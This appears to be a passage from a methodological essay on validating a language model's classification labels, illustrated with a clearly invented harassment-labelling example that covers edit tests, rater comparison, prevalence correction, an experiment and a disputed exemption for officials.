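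If the labels change little when the definition changes, the model may have ignored the definitions, so it makes sense to test first whether it can apply them. The evaluator also has to include definitions that people actually defend, since almost any label will look stable if the alternatives barely differ. Even a large and careful comparison won't show which definition is best.

### Matching the tests to the standard

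The four standards of correctness call for different tests.

| What makes the label correct | Most useful tests | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the case | Edits, other measures, outcomes | Whether the measures share a mistake |
| A written rule | Edits based on the rule, splitting it into parts, comparison with people trained to apply it | Whether the rule is a good one |
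| A purpose | Outcomes, rival definitions | Whether the purpose is worth serving |
| A legitimate procedure | Comparison with the procedure's own decisions, the spread of people's judgments | Whether the procedure deserves its authority |

Labelling tests are least useful for judging whether a procedure was fair. A platform could show that its model matches an appeals board's decisions 99% of the time, but someone would still have to examine the board itself.

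### A complete evaluation of "harassment"

The platform and all the numbers in this example are invented. The platform labels a private conversation as harassment if someone's messages target a particular person and either threaten that person or continue after that person has asked the sender to stop. It wants to hide such messages so that recipients don't feel driven off the platform. The label therefore has to follow the written rule and serve that purpose.

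The platform has 200,000 conversations a month. Its model gives the same label on 99% of repeated runs, which shows only that random error is small. The evaluators ask five trained raters to apply the rule to a random sample of 2,000 conversations, and the majority finds harassment in 60 of them.

Next, the evaluators take conversations that break the rule only because the sender ignored a request to stop, and they delete the request. The label should change every time, but it changes in only 40% of cases. They then ask the model three separate questions, about the target, the threat and the request, and combine the answers according to the rule. They also ask recipients whether they felt harassed.

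| Invented results | One question | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Label unchanged after harmless edits | 96% | 95% |
| Label changed after deleting the request to stop | 40% | 88% |
| F1 against the trained raters | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with recipients' reports of harassment | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with amount of swearing | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The single question seems to have mostly detected swearing. The evaluators adopt the three questions, which flag 8,000 conversations a month, or 4.0%. In the random sample, the three questions flag 78 conversations (3.9%), while the raters flag 60 (3.0%). The corrected estimate is 4.0 + (3.0 − 3.9) = 3.1%, with a margin of error of about 0.5 points. The raters' labels alone would have given 3.0%, with a margin of about 0.75 points. A report on how common harassment is should use the corrected figure.

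Correcting the total doesn't correct individual labels. Of the 78 flags in the sample, 24 did not match the raters' majority judgment. At that rate, the platform would wrongly hide messages in about 2,500 conversations a month, so it needs a person to check the flags or a quick way for users to appeal.

To test whether the flags serve their purpose, the evaluators first look at a month in which the platform took no action. Within 30 days, 9% of recipients in flagged conversations closed their accounts, compared with 4% of equally active recipients in other conversations. This suggests that the flags identify people at risk of leaving, but not that hiding messages would help. The platform then runs an experiment on 6,000 flagged conversations that contain no threats, since it would be wrong to leave threats in place for a test. It hides further messages in a randomly chosen half of them, and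 in the other half it only offers the recipient a button to block the sender. Recipients close their accounts in 6% of the conversations with hidden messages and 8% of the others, so hiding the messages helps a little.

The five raters split three to two on 50 of the 2,000 conversations. When they see more of each conversation's history, they settle 30 of these, mostly cases of friends trading mock insults. In the other 20, people keep writing to an elected official about her work after she has asked them to stop. The raters agree about what happened, but some think anyone may end a conversation, while others think an official has to remain reachable by the people she represents.

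The evaluators relabel all the conversations, this time exempting messages to officials about their work. This removes 1,500 of the 8,000 flags, or about 19%. The test shows how much the number of flags depends on the exemption, but not whether the platform should adopt it.

### What checks the tests

Each of these tests relies on a further judgment. The edits depend on someone's view of which changes matter, and the three questions depend on the rule. Recipients may misremember what happened to them, and someone chose account closures as the outcome. Validation could not begin if every judgment first needed its own validated test.

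A test can rest on judgments that are open to doubt, as long as they are less disputed than the label it tests. People who argue about what counts as harassment can usually agree on whether a message contains a request to stop, or whether an account has closed. If they can't agree on those judgments either, the test is of little use.

Combining tests that could go wrong in different ways also helps. Trained raters may lack context, recipients may exaggerate, and people close accounts for many reasons. These errors are largely unrelated, so they are unlikely to make a bad label look good in all three tests. That protection is much weaker if the tests share a source. If the same ten moderators had written the rule, chosen the edits and labelled the sample, the three results would provide little more evidence than one. Using one language model to check another carries a similar risk.

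A conflict between tests can show which judgment to re-examine. Pita suggests that if the combined answers consistently differ from the human labels in the same way, the people may be the ones relying on a shortcut. This is only a hypothesis, and without independent reasons to trust the questions, they could just as easily be at fault.

None of this helps with the elected official. The evaluators could hire more raters, survey the official and the people who write to her, or measure how many officials leave the platform. Both sides could accept all the results and still disagree about whether she may cut people off, because they disagree about how much her peace matters compared with other people's access to her. Any test that produced a verdict would have to assume an answer to that question. Someone with the authority to decide will have to do so, knowing that the decision affects about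 1,500 conversations a month.
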